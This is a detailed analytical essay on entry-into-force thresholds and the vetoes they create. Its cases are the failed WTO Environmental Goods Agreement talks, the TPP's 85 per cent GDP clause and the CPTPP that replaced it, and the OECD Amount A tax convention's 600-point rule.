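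Iceland, Israel, Liechtenstein and Turkey later joined the Environmental Goods Agreement negotiations, bringing the total to 18 participants representing 46 WTO members. China took part, but Brazil, India and South Africa did not. According to CSIS, the original participants accounted for roughly 90 per cent of trade in the goods under negotiation.

Draft texts contained thresholds of both 80 and 90 per cent. The other participants could not have reached even 80 per cent without China, so China could have blocked the agreement under either threshold. China favoured 90 per cent and wanted to count imports as well as exports. Counting imports would have given India a veto. The participants could pass the threshold without India if only exports counted but, according to CSIS, not if imports were included. This was presumably because India imported more of these goods than it exported.

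China feared cheap imports from Indian factories, while India feared that Chinese manufactured goods would flood its market.

China also proposed a snapback, a kind of remedy that the medicines agreement lacked. It would have let participants restore their tariffs if their share of world trade in the products fell below 70 per cent and a non-participant held at least 3 per cent. The threshold would then have continued to protect participants after the agreement entered into force.

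The medicines participants had a share of 78 per cent in 2018, so they could not yet have used a snapback clause set at 70 per cent. If their share went on falling at the average pace since 1995, it would reach 70 per cent in about 2033, nearly forty years after the agreement began. The clause would therefore deal with a large shift in trade, but only after a long period of free riding. The restored tariffs would presumably also apply to other participants under MFN, so governments might hesitate to use the clause even when they could.

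### The collapse of December 2016

The list of products peaked at 411. By August 2016 the chair, an Australian official, had reduced it to 304 tariff lines, and the participants tentatively agreed to speed up the talks on that basis. Ministers came to Geneva on the first weekend of December to finish the talks.

Raja (2016), in *No deal at EGA pluri talks, no date for resumption either*, reports that the EU and the United States, which co-chaired the meeting, put forward a revised, longer list near the end of the meeting, on Sunday 4 December. China rejected it and offered its own list of about 231 products. The EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said that most countries thought they could accept the chairs' list, but that China's added or removed so many sensitive products that nobody could deal with it in a couple of hours. Malmström was not a neutral observer, but Turkey's economy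 minister also complained that delegations had no time to study China's list.

According to CSIS, China's list left out gas turbines, certain electric motors, gas controls and parts for polysilicon solar panels. Other participants also had disputes among themselves. Canada and New Zealand, for example, disagreed with Japan and Taiwan over lumber (Fox News, 2016).

Many of the goods were also hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Customs authorities may give a muffler for a wind turbine the same code as one for an aircraft. The negotiators never agreed on a definition of an environmental good, so they had no test to apply when one government objected to a product that another wanted to include.

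### Why the talks failed

Wang (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Unfinished Business*, stresses that the gains from the negotiations were uneven, as rich countries were keener to sell environmental goods to emerging economies than those economies were to buy them. Tariff levels are consistent with this. High-income countries charged only about 0.5 per cent on average on the APEC products, so they had few cuts left to offer. For environmental goods more broadly, average tariffs were around 6 per cent in Southeast Asia and 7 per cent in South America.

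This explains well why most emerging economies stayed away, but it is less convincing for China, which had joined and stood to sell a great deal. One study that CSIS cites predicted that the agreement would raise China's exports of environmental goods by 27 billion dollars. Other studies put the gain in world trade at 24 billion, so none of these estimates deserves much weight. China asked for easier terms as a developing country, including the right to keep tariffs of up to 5 per cent on a twentieth of the products. But it had also bargained for slower cuts in the ITA expansion, and the parties had still reached an agreement.

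India and Brazil were absent from the start, and the talks went through eighteen rounds without them. India's Export-Import Bank said openly that India could free ride, that most of its customers for these goods were not taking part, and that joining would threaten its own producers. India also stayed out of the ITA expansion. The two countries' absence from the talks probably did most harm indirectly, because it prompted China to demand a higher threshold and a snapback.

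Bicycles have become the best-known explanation for the collapse of the WTO talks on environmental goods. China wanted them on the list and the EU did not, because the EU's bicycle industry employed 90,000 people. Everyone CSIS interviewed pointed to the issue. *EU blames China for WTO environmental trade talks collapse* (Miles) reports Malmström's view that bicycles had become totemic only for China.

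Bicycle tariffs mattered less economically than the dispute over them suggests. Since 1993 the EU has charged anti-dumping duties (extra duties on goods it judges to be sold below a fair price) on Chinese bicycles, starting at 30.6 per cent and later rising to 48.5 per cent. The agreement would have abolished only ordinary tariffs and let governments keep anti-dumping duties, so most of the protection against China could have stayed. An EU negotiator told CSIS that the EU might have given way, at least on bicycle parts, if China had made concessions elsewhere. Governments could also have dropped bicycles, as they had dropped consumer electronics in 1996. The dispute would probably not have stopped a deal that was otherwise ready, but lumber, batteries, turbines and motors were also unsettled.

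Musch and De Ville, in *Paradigms in the trade–climate nexus*, also discuss protectionist wrangling over the product list as an explanation for the environmental talks' failure. This explanation fits the record better than bicycles alone. But the ITA expansion succeeded despite the same kind of wrangling, with the same participant at the centre. Winslett credits the expansion's success to a narrow subject, a group smaller than the whole WTO, a focus on tariffs, and the absence of a nationalist backlash. The environmental talks also had the first three.

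The technology and environmental talks differed most clearly in what happened after they broke down. The technology talks stopped twice in 2013 and stalled again in December 2014, but each time the negotiators had another year or so to try again under the same American president. The environmental talks broke down four weeks after Donald Trump's election. Malmström said the participants would continue in 2017, but Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, was not interested in open agreements because they allowed free riding.

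The US election may also have affected the last round, though people who followed the talks disagree about how. Some thought China was trying to get what it could before the opportunity closed. Others suspected that it no longer wanted a deal and made demands it knew the others would refuse. The evidence does not show which is right. The product disputes are enough to explain why there was no agreement on 4 December, but the change of government in Washington better explains why the talks did not resume.

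The talks have not resumed. In 2021 two groups in the US Congress, one from each party, asked the Biden administration to restart them, and its trade representative promised to consult on the idea. CSIS recommended that the United States accept an 80 per cent threshold and China's snapback at 70 per cent, but many of the experts it interviewed doubted that a new negotiation was feasible. That year, 53 WTO members were discussing trade and the environment more generally. Wang found that by 2022 no country was calling for the negotiations to resume, although the WTO had never formally announced their failure.

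## The Trans-Pacific Partnership and its 85 per cent of GDP condition

The change of government in Washington that kept the environmental talks from resuming also stopped the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a much broader trade agreement among twelve countries. Its coverage threshold was based on GDP, and the United States' share was so large that the agreement could not take effect without it. The other eleven countries replaced the TPP within two years, keeping most of its text but not the threshold.

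The TPP grew out of an agreement among Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. By the time ministers signed it in Auckland on 4 February 2016, Australia, Canada, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Vietnam had joined. The twelve countries produced about 40 per cent of world GDP. Besides abolishing most tariffs among its members, the agreement covered investment, state-owned companies, public purchasing and intellectual property.

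### Article 30.5

The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Final Provisions* gives three routes to entry into force. The simplest was for all twelve signatories to notify New Zealand, the depositary, that they had completed their domestic procedures. The agreement would take effect sixty days later.

If any of the twelve signatories had not ratified the agreement within two years of signature, it could start without them. At least six signatories, which together had "at least 85 per cent of the combined gross domestic product" of the twelve in 2013, had to give notice that they had ratified. If they had met this test by 4 February 2018, the agreement would have taken effect sixty days after that date, in early April. Otherwise, it would take effect sixty days after enough signatories to meet the test had ratified, however long that took.

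The last route to entry into force under Article 30.5 removed the deadline but kept the 85 per cent of GDP threshold. The article did not provide for a fallback meeting like those in the cocoa and timber agreements, and the final provisions did not allow provisional application.

If the agreement took effect under the 85 per cent test, a signatory that ratified later would also need the existing parties' approval, as Inside Trade's *TPP Could Subject Parties To Implementation Review Before Entry Into Force* pointed out. The parties would have thirty days to decide. This gave governments a reason to ratify early that they did not have under the cocoa agreement, which latecomers could join whenever they were ready.

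The clause specified International Monetary Fund (IMF) GDP figures in US dollars at current prices, but not which edition to use. The IMF revises these figures from one edition to the next. In April 2015 it put American GDP for 2014 at 17,419 billion dollars, and a year later it put it at 17,348 billion. Such revisions could matter only if a group of countries had a combined share of GDP very close to 85 per cent.

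### Two blocking parties

The World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2013* (2021) gives figures for all twelve signatories, totalling 27.8 trillion dollars. These figures may differ slightly from the IMF figures that the clause required.

| Signatory | 2013 GDP, billion dollars | Share (%) | Left without it (%) | Blocks alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16,768 | 60.3 | 39.7 | yes |
| Japan | 4,920 | 17.7 | 82.3 | yes |
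| Canada | 1,827 | 6.6 | 93.4 | no |
| Australia | 1,560 | 5.6 | 94.4 | no |
| Mexico | 1,261 | 4.5 | 95.5 | no |
| Malaysia | 313 | 1.1 | 98.9 | no |
| Singapore | 298 | 1.1 | 98.9 | no |
| Chile | 277 | 1.0 | 99.0 | no |
| Peru | 202 | 0.7 | 99.3 | no |
| New Zealand | 186 | 0.7 | 99.3 | no |
| Vietnam | 171 | 0.6 | 99.4 | no |
| Brunei | 16 | 0.1 | 99.9 | no |

The United States and Japan each had more than 15 per cent, so each had a veto. The other ten had 22.0 per cent between them. Japan's margin was fairly small, but the result does not depend on the choice of dataset or year. Nakata, an economist at a Japanese research firm, used IMF figures for 2014 in the overview *環太平洋パートナーシップ（TPP）協定* (2016). These figures put the United States at 62.0 per cent and Japan at 16.4, and Nakata also concluded that both had to ratify.

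The United States and Japan could not bring the agreement into force by themselves, since they had 78.0 per cent of the signatories' combined GDP and needed at least four partners. Some combinations of partners would still have fallen short. Without Canada, Australia and Mexico, the seven smallest economies would have brought the total to only 83.3 per cent.

The edition of the data might have affected whether some groups met the threshold. On the World Bank's figures, the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Vietnam and Brunei together had 84.97 per cent of the signatories' combined GDP, about 8 billion dollars short. If American GDP had been revised upward by 71 billion dollars, the size of the IMF's change for 2014, the group would have passed the threshold.

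### Why the others accepted the vetoes

Japan proposed the threshold, according to Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015). The 85 per cent figure suited Japan because it gave both Japan and the United States a veto. At 80 per cent, the other eleven countries could have brought the agreement into force without Japan, and only the United States would have had a veto.

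Free riding can't explain why ten other governments agreed to the 85 per cent condition. The TPP was a free trade agreement covering substantially all trade among its members, so it fell under the exception to the MFN rule, and members could limit their tariff cuts to one another. A signatory that failed to ratify would not have gained the new access to their markets. The agreement therefore needed no threshold to stop outsiders from benefiting.

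The 85 per cent threshold protected governments that had made concessions to get into the largest markets. Japan, for example, had agreed to lower its tariff on beef from 38.5 per cent to 9 per cent over about sixteen years. Malaysia and Vietnam had agreed to open part of their public purchasing to foreign bidders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* noted that governments could present such reforms at home as "a tradeoff for greater access to the large U.S. market". Without the threshold, the agreement could have bound a government to its reforms without improving its access to the American market.

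GDP was only a rough measure of what each country stood to gain, because many of these markets were already partly open. The United States had free trade agreements with Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Singapore, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) Countries*. Japan had agreements with eight of the signatories. The United States and Japan had no agreement with each other, and New Zealand was the only other signatory that had no agreement with either of them. Mexico already had agreements with both, so it stood to gain much less from their ratification than New Zealand did, yet the formula gave their GDP the same weight for every signatory.

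GDP is also a poor measure of how much a country wants an agreement. The US International Trade Commission estimated that the TPP would raise American output by 0.15 per cent. Japan's government expected its economy to gain 2.59 per cent, although Nakata cautions that this assumed a virtuous circle of rising productivity, wages and employment. The two estimates are not comparable in detail, but they suggest that the United States, with the largest share of the signatories' combined GDP, had relatively little to lose if the agreement failed.

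The 85 per cent condition protected the other parties from being bound without the United States, but only until the agreement entered into force. Under Article 30.6, any party could then withdraw on six months' notice, and the agreement would remain in force for the rest. The United States could have ratified, brought the agreement into force and left within a year. The other parties could then have withdrawn too, but the threshold would not have released them automatically.

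### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, Japan notified New Zealand that it had completed its domestic procedures for the agreement, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Notification of Completion of Domestic Procedures for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) Agreement* (2017). Three days later Trump ordered the American withdrawal. On 30 January the United States wrote to New Zealand that it did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations from its signature, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement (TPP)*.

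Japan had ratified without much risk, because the threshold kept the agreement from taking effect while the United States stayed out. The same was true when New Zealand ratified on 11 May. New Zealand's trade minister said the pact "remains valuable both economically and strategically". The Japan Times' *New Zealand ratifies TPP despite U.S. withdrawal* (2017) reported that Japan, New Zealand and some other signatories were already discussing how to bring the agreement into force without the United States.

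The eleven remaining signatories could not bring the agreement into force under Article 30.5. Even if all of them had ratified, they would have had only 39.7 per cent of the original signatories' combined GDP, less than half of the 85 per cent required. Nor could they amend the agreement, because only parties could do that and it had no parties until it entered into force, so they needed a new treaty.

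Ministers met in Chile in March 2017 and in Vietnam in May and November, and reached a broad agreement in November. Officials settled the text in Japan in January 2018. This chronology comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *TPP協定の経済効果分析* (2023). The eleven countries signed the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) in Santiago on 8 March 2018.

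### A short treaty with a new entry clause

The new agreement has only seven articles and an annex. Article 1 incorporates the TPP by reference, except for its articles on accession, entry into force, withdrawal and authentic texts (Global Affairs Canada, *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*). Article 2 suspends the provisions listed in the annex until the parties agree to restore them.

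The Hinrich Foundation (2018), which studies trade in Asia, counts 22 items suspended by the annex. The largest group concerns intellectual property. The parties suspended all or part of eleven articles in that chapter, including those on longer patents to make up for official delays, the length of copyright and the protection of test data for biologic drugs. The Congressional Research Service had listed stronger protection of this kind among the main benefits of the TPP for the United States. Once the United States withdrew, the other countries no longer had to accept these provisions in return for access to its market.

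Article 3 replaced the GDP test with a count of ratifying countries. The agreement would enter into force sixty days after ratification by at least six signatories or at least 50 per cent of them, "whichever is smaller". Half of the eleven signatories is five and a half, so both conditions required six countries. The percentage would have mattered only if a government had dropped out before signing, since five ratifications would then have been enough for ten signatories.

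Under this clause, at least six countries would have had to hold out to keep the agreement from entering into force, so none could block it alone. If the eleven had kept an 85 per cent test based on their combined GDP, Japan, with 44.6 per cent, and Canada, with 16.6 per cent, would each have had a veto. Australia, with 14.1 per cent, would have narrowly missed having one.

The new clause gave small countries less protection. The six smallest economies had about a tenth of the eleven signatories' combined GDP, but their ratifications could have brought the agreement into force among themselves. A government that wanted to be sure of Japan's participation had to wait for Japan to ratify first.

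The dates in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* show that Japan was among the earliest:

| Signatory | Ratification | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 28 June 2018 | 30 December 2018 |
| Japan | 6 July 2018 | 30 December 2018 |
| Singapore | 19 July 2018 | 30 December 2018 |
| Canada and New Zealand | 26 October 2018 | 30 December 2018 |
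| Australia | 31 October 2018 | 30 December 2018 |
| Vietnam | 15 November 2018 | 14 January 2019 |
| Peru | 21 July 2021 | 19 September 2021 |
| Malaysia | 30 September 2022 | 29 November 2022 |
| Chile | 23 December 2022 | 21 February 2023 |
| Brunei | 13 May 2023 | 12 July 2023 |

Australia's ratification was the sixth and started the sixty-day wait before the agreement entered into force. It raised the ratifying countries' share of the eleven signatories' GDP from 77.0 to 91.1 per cent, so an 85 per cent test would have been met on the same day. Removing the GDP test therefore did not speed up the agreement, but it meant that nobody had to worry about whether Canada's or Japan's legislature would approve it.

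The CPTPP also made entry easier for signatories that ratified late. Under the TPP's 85 per cent route, Peru, Malaysia, Chile and Brunei would have needed the approval of the existing parties. The CPTPP instead took effect for each country sixty days after it ratified, even for Brunei, which took more than five years to do so.

The members used a similar count when the United Kingdom applied to join. Its accession protocol needed ratification by the United Kingdom and every existing party, but after fifteen months the United Kingdom and any six existing parties were enough. Canada and Mexico had not ratified when that period ended in October 2024, and the protocol took effect without them on 15 December.

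### What the repair cost

The largest loss was the American market. In 2014 the eleven had a combined GDP of 10.6 trillion dollars, compared with 28.0 trillion with the United States. The loss mainly affected Brunei, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand and Vietnam, which had no existing trade agreement with the United States, while the other six kept the access they already had.

Nakata's trade figures show that Japan gave up most of the new market it had bargained for in the TPP when it accepted the CPTPP. Japan had no trade agreement with three of the other TPP signatories: the United States, which accounted for 15.1 per cent of Japan's trade in 2015, Canada (1.3 per cent) and New Zealand (0.4 per cent). The TPP would have brought this 16.8 per cent of Japan's trade under an agreement, but the CPTPP, without the United States, added only 1.7 per cent. That figure understates Japan's gain, because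 the CPTPP also improved on some of its older agreements.

The CPTPP took effect only about nine months after the earliest date the TPP could have done so under its two-year route. Japan and New Zealand had to complete their domestic procedures twice.

The eleven remaining countries could repair the agreement mainly because, unlike the participants in the Information Technology Agreement's expansion, they could withhold the benefits from a large country that stayed out. Japan's lower beef tariff, for instance, would apply to Australian beef but not to American beef, and this disadvantage might give the United States a reason to return.

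Most of the bargain also still worked among the eleven remaining countries. Australia's promises to Vietnam, for example, were worth about as much to Vietnam without the United States. The Hinrich Foundation found that the eleven left their country-specific commitments on goods, services, investment and public purchasing unchanged, so they did not have to reopen years of bargaining over individual products. The United States also has a veto over the Amount A tax convention, but if it stayed out, the other countries would have much less to offer one another.

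The eleven remaining signatories deliberately left room for the United States to return. They suspended the provisions it had wanted instead of deleting them, and Article 6 lets any party request a review of the CPTPP if the TPP is about to enter into force or is unlikely to do so. The TPP has no expiry date. If the United States ratified it, the GDP of the United States, Japan and New Zealand would count towards the 85 per cent, and three more ratifications could be enough to bring the original agreement into force.

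## The Amount A tax convention: how its threshold works

The United States can block the Amount A convention alone, as it could the TPP, because it holds too much of what the entry clause measures. The TPP's negotiators weighted countries by GDP. The tax negotiators weighted them by the number of very large, very profitable companies based there, and kept these weights for several decisions after entry into force. The convention is not yet in force. Its text, which the OECD released in October 2023 as *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, has 53 articles and nine annexes. (Pillar One is the part of the OECD-led tax plan that contains Amount A.)

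### A worked example

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. An online business can earn billions from customers in a country where it has no such presence. Amount A would give that country a right to tax based on sales alone.

Amount A applies to multinational groups with revenue above 20 billion euros and pre-tax profit above 10 per cent of revenue. A group that newly passes these limits must also have exceeded the 10 per cent margin in at least two of the previous four years, and on average over five years. Amount A excludes profits from regulated finance and from extracting oil, gas and minerals. The OECD (2023) estimated that 106 groups would have qualified in 2021.

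If a group's profit is *P* and its revenue is *R*, the profit open to the new tax is

*A* = 25% × (*P* − 10% × *R*).

Each country's part of *A* is proportional to its part of the group's revenue.

Suppose a group has revenue of 40 billion euros and profit of 10 billion. Ten per cent of revenue is 4 billion, so the excess profit is 6 billion, and a quarter of that is 1.5 billion. If customers in one country provide 3.2 billion of the revenue, or 8 per cent, that country could tax 8 per cent of the 1.5 billion, which is 120 million. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, it would collect 30 million.

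A country would collect less under Amount A from a group that already had a profitable subsidiary there, because it can tax that subsidiary under the existing rules. *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023), a set of OECD factsheets, gives the steps of the calculation. They start from a routine level of profit, based on the group's depreciation and payroll in the country. If a group has 40 billion euros of revenue and 8 billion euros of depreciation and payroll worldwide, ten per cent of its revenue is 4 billion euros, so its routine profit in each country is 50 cents for each euro of depreciation and payroll there.

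If the subsidiary has 320 million of depreciation and payroll, its routine profit is 160 million. The rules use 3 per cent of local sales instead if that is higher, but here it is only 96 million. If the subsidiary earns 220 million, 60 million of that is excess profit, which the country can already tax. The rules subtract 90 per cent of this excess, or 54 million, because the subsidiary has little payroll for its sales and so presumably does mostly marketing and distribution. This reduces the 120 million to 66 million, and the tax from 30 million to 16.5 million. For subsidiaries with more substance, the rules subtract only 35 per cent, or 25 per cent in poorer countries. They subtract nothing if local profit is below 50 million.

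### Which countries give up tax

Amount A applies to existing profit, so another country already has the right to tax the 1.5 billion in the example. Unless that country gives relief, the group pays tax on the same profit twice. The convention therefore requires certain countries either to exempt the profit or to credit the tax paid elsewhere.

Relief comes first from the countries where the group earns the most profit per euro of depreciation and payroll, typically those where it holds patents and other intangible assets. The first tier contains countries where this return is more than fifteen times the group's average. In the example, the group earns 10 billion in profit on 8 billion of depreciation and payroll, an average return of 125 per cent, so the first tier covers countries with returns above 1,875 per cent.

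If the group keeps its patents in a low-tax country and earns 4 billion there on only 100 million of depreciation and payroll, its return there is 4,000 per cent. About 2.1 billion of that profit lies above the first-tier line, more than the 1.5 billion that needs relief. The low-tax country would therefore give all of the relief, and the group's home country, where its ultimate parent entity is resident, would give none.

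If the group instead earned 9 billion of its 10 billion profit at home, with half of its depreciation and payroll there, its return at home would be 225 per cent. That is too low for the first tier but high enough for the second, which starts at one and a half times the average, or 187.5 per cent. Of the home profit, 1.5 billion is above that level. If no other country's return were above it, the home country would give all the relief.

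The OECD estimates that about 70 per cent of the taxing rights that Amount A moves would come from investment hubs, defined as places where the stock of inward foreign investment exceeds 150 per cent of GDP. Home countries would lose less in total than one might expect. Under one set of assumptions, congressional tax staff estimated that the United States would have lost 1.4 billion dollars of federal revenue if the system had applied in 2021, according to EY's *Ways & Means Subpanel holds OECD Pillar One hearing* (2024).

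The system still depends on home countries. The parent company would normally pay the tax in every customer country and file a single Amount A return with its own tax authority, which would pass the return on to the others. Existing treaties are another obstacle, because the convention overrides tax treaties between its parties but not their treaties with outsiders (OECD slides, 2023). If the United States stayed out, a party that taxed an American parent on sales alone would probably break its treaty with the United States.

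If a country that should give relief has not joined, Article 4 reduces the Amount A profit that each customer country can tax by the missing country's share of the relief. In both versions of the example, one country gives all the relief, so the 120 million falls to zero if that country stays out. For the first two years after the convention enters into force, the reduction applies whichever country is missing. After that, it applies only where the customer country has a tax treaty with the missing country.

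In *The Long Road to Pillar One Implementation*, Parrinello, Barake and Pouhaër (2023) wrote that Amount A could reach only companies based in countries that had joined the convention. This was three months before the OECD released the text, which allows another company in the group to pay when the parent is resident in a country that has not joined. Such groups therefore do not seem to escape the tax entirely, but the reduction in Article 4 could still leave little to tax.

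### Why digital services taxes have to go

The companies' home countries want digital services taxes removed in return for Amount A. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges Arising* (2023) lists preventing the spread of these taxes as one of the reform's aims.

Home countries object partly to the form of the taxes. Minor (2024), a witness at a congressional hearing, noted that the taxes fall outside tax treaties, apply to gross revenue and cannot be credited. A company may therefore owe the tax even in a year when it loses money, and its home country need not offset the tax.

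Under Article 38, parties must stop applying the digital services taxes listed in Annex A. Under Article 39, a party that keeps such a tax, or introduces a new one, receives no Amount A profit while the tax applies. A new tax counts as a digital services tax if it depends mainly on where customers or users are, it falls in law or in practice on foreign companies, and the government treats it as outside its tax treaties. The ban protects all companies, including those too small for Amount A.

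A government could lose money on an individual company. Several European countries charged 3 per cent of revenue. If the group in the example were an online business without a local subsidiary, 3 per cent of its 3.2 billion of local sales would be 96 million, against 30 million from Amount A. But Amount A also covers drug makers, luxury brands and other companies that a digital services tax would miss. Parrinello and colleagues compared estimated gains from Amount A with what five countries had collected from their digital taxes:

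| Million euros | Amount A, estimate for 2020 | Digital services tax, 2020 or 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 574 | 416 |
| France | 571 | 375 |
| Italy | 285 | 233 |
| Spain | 261 | 166 |
| Austria | 117 | 43 |

These estimates assume that every country takes part. Parrinello and colleagues expected gross Amount A revenue to fall by 41 per cent for developed countries and 52 per cent for developing countries other than China if the United States stayed out. They found that France and Austria would still gain overall, but that for Italy and Spain the result depended on whether the United States joined. The threshold protects Italy and Spain from having to repeal a tax that raises more than its replacement.

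Countries with digital services taxes would not lose revenue by ratifying early. A country must drop its tax only from the first calendar year that begins at least six months after the convention enters into force for that country, so a government that ratified years before the others could keep collecting the tax until then.

### Thirty ratifications and 600 points

Article 48 requires at least thirty ratifications, from states that together have at least 600 points under Annex I. Each country's points are supposed to represent its share, out of a thousand, of the parent companies of the groups that Amount A would cover.

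| Jurisdiction | Points | Jurisdiction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 486 | India | 15 |
| China | 94 | Netherlands | 15 |
| Hong Kong | 88 | Spain | 15 |
| France | 56 | South Korea | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 49 | Belgium | 9 |
| Japan | 47 | Canada | 6 |
| Germany | 45 | Denmark | 4 |
| Switzerland | 34 | Mexico | 2 |
| Ireland | 21 | Saudi Arabia | 2 |

All other jurisdictions have zero, and the total is 999.

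The annex does not explain how the negotiators calculated these numbers, but they probably pooled several years of data. About a hundred groups are covered, so one group should be worth roughly ten points, yet Mexico and Saudi Arabia have only two points each. Pooling would produce such small entries, because a group that qualified in only one year out of five would count for a fifth as much as one that qualified every year. All eighteen entries match the rounded shares of a pool of 467 yearly appearances, 227 of them by American groups. Over five years, that averages 93 groups a year, which fits the OECD's estimate of between 74 and 106 for each year from 2017 to 2021. Rounding would also explain why the total is not 1,000.

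Pooling makes the table less dependent on any one year, which matters because the number of groups can change quickly. The OECD's *Economic Impact Assessment of the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023) counted 75 groups in 2020 and 108 in 2021. Unlike with the Montreal Protocol, nobody has to collect statistics or argue about them when the ratifications arrive, because the annex lists the points.

Unlike the points condition, the requirement of thirty ratifications ensures that Amount A starts as a broad system and not as an arrangement among the home countries of large companies. Only seventeen states have points (Hong Kong also has points but is not a state), so at least thirteen of the first thirty ratifications must come from countries with none. These countries contribute mostly customers, and no individual country among them is indispensable.

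### Which groups of countries reach 600

The convention needs 600 of 999 points to enter into force, so a country or group of countries must hold at least 400 to block it. Only the United States has that many on its own.

| Ratifying countries (among those with points) | Points | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 513 | no |
| United States and China, without Hong Kong | 580 | no |
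| United States, France and United Kingdom | 591 | no |
| Everyone except China with Hong Kong, France, United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Ireland | 599 | no |
| United States, France, United Kingdom and Belgium | 600 | yes |
| United States and the seven EU members with points | 651 | yes |
| United States, China and Hong Kong | 668 | yes |

If every country except the United States ratified, the convention would still be 87 points short of the threshold. Parrinello and colleagues had already concluded from their own list of companies that American ratification was necessary.

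The United States needs 114 more points from others to reach the threshold. It could get them from China and Hong Kong, or from Europe without China, so neither China nor Europe has a veto. Only states can join, so the European Union cannot act as a single party. Even if it could, it would not have a veto, because its seven members with points (Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) have only 165 between them.

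Countries other than the United States could block the convention only through a very wide boycott. China with Hong Kong, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Ireland together have exactly 400 points, so if all six stayed out, the others would reach 599, one short of the threshold. If Ireland ratified, the boycott would fail unless Switzerland, the only remaining country besides the United States with at least as many points, took its place. China with Hong Kong, all the EU members and the United Kingdom together have 396 points, four too few to block.

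Hong Kong has 88 points, more than any state except the United States and China. Under Article 42, China can declare, when it ratifies or at any other time, that the convention also applies to Hong Kong, and Hong Kong's points are then added to China's. If China ratified without such a declaration, it would contribute only 94 points, and the United States and China would need another 20 from elsewhere, which Ireland could supply with its 21.

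The United States also wants an option to apply the convention jointly to itself and to territories that were not members of the Inclusive Framework in July 2023, presumably places such as Puerto Rico. Some other members oppose this. The option would not affect the threshold, because no such territory has points.

### A second decision before the convention starts

Once both conditions are met, the depositary, the OECD's Secretary-General, must call a meeting of the ratifying states within three months to decide whether the convention will enter into force and on what date. The decision needs a simple majority of the states that have ratified, and those in favour must again have at least 600 points.

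The states must take account of who has joined, "in particular the level of participation" by countries expected to give relief, because the points alone don't ensure that these countries join. Luxembourg and Singapore probably count as investment hubs and might have to give a good deal of relief, but they have no points because none of the groups in the table has its parent there. The first condition could be met without them, even though their absence would reduce what the countries where customers are receive. A government worried about this can vote against starting the convention.

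The ratifying states should also be geographically diverse and account for about 60 per cent of world GDP or more. Article 48 describes this as a goal, so the states could start with less. The GDP figure gives some weight to countries with many customers and few large multinationals, which the points do not take into account.

The voting rule creates vetoes that do not exist at the first stage. For example, if thirty states ratify and only the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Belgium have points, with exactly 600 between them, each of the four could stop the decision, including Belgium with its 9 points. The other twenty-six could together stop it too, because it needs sixteen votes and the four have only four.

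If the thirty were instead the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the EU's 27 members, they would have 734 points, 134 more than they need, so only the United States could block alone. The EU's members could block by voting together, because the other three would have only 569 points and three of the thirty votes.

Even if the United States had ratified the convention with Senate approval under one president, a later president who opposed it could therefore vote against starting it. A new government in another country could do the same, but that would usually matter less because the remaining countries could go ahead without its vote.

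If the meeting does not reach a decision, the ratifying states meet again every six months, or less often if they prefer, until they do. New ratifications in the meantime can provide the missing points or votes. Unlike the cocoa agreement's fallback meetings, where governments could go ahead with whatever shares they had, these meetings cannot take place until the states have 600 points, and no meeting can lower that number. The convention sets no deadline for reaching it and has no fallback clause, so the convention stays out of force for as long as the United States does not ratify.

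Countries that ratify after the starting date has been decided can join without anyone's approval, unlike latecomers under the TPP's 85 per cent route. Their only disadvantage is that they had no vote on that date. The convention enters into force for them about three months after they ratify, and its tax rules apply from the first calendar year that begins at least six months after that.

### Counting companies instead of profits

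A group that barely passes the limits counts as much as one of the most profitable companies in the world. Parrinello and colleagues identified 68 covered groups and estimated how much profit Amount A would move from each home country's companies. They estimated 45 million euros for Canada's single group and about 2 billion for Hong Kong's, but each group made up 1.5 per cent of the total count.

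The OECD has published totals but no breakdown of profits by home country, so the figures from Parrinello and colleagues are the best available for a comparison. The two sources overlap only partly. For example, they classify Chinese companies differently, so it is safer to combine China and Hong Kong.

| Home country | Annex I points | Share of the 68 groups (%) | Share of Amount A profit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
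| United States | 486 | 45.6 | 57.9 |
| China with Hong Kong | 182 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| France | 56 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Japan | 47 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Germany | 45 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Switzerland | 34 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Ireland | 21 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| South Korea | 11 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

If the negotiators had based the threshold on profits, the United States would still have a veto and every other country would have less influence. The United States has 57.9 per cent of the profits, so it could reach 60 per cent with any one of China, Switzerland, France, the United Kingdom, South Korea or Japan. All the other countries together have 42.1 per cent and would need more than 40 per cent to block, so a boycott would fail if any one of those six refused to take part. Switzerland and South Korea would gain weight relative to Germany, whose three groups are less profitable.

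Counting companies also makes the American veto less secure in the long run. Parrinello and colleagues count 68 groups, 31 of them American. If four of the 31 had been based elsewhere, the other countries would have had 41 groups, just over 60 per cent, and could have gone ahead without the United States. Under the Annex I points, the United States would have to lose 87 points, equivalent to about eight companies, before the others could do so. Because the points are fixed, none of this affects entry into force unless the negotiators rewrite the annex.

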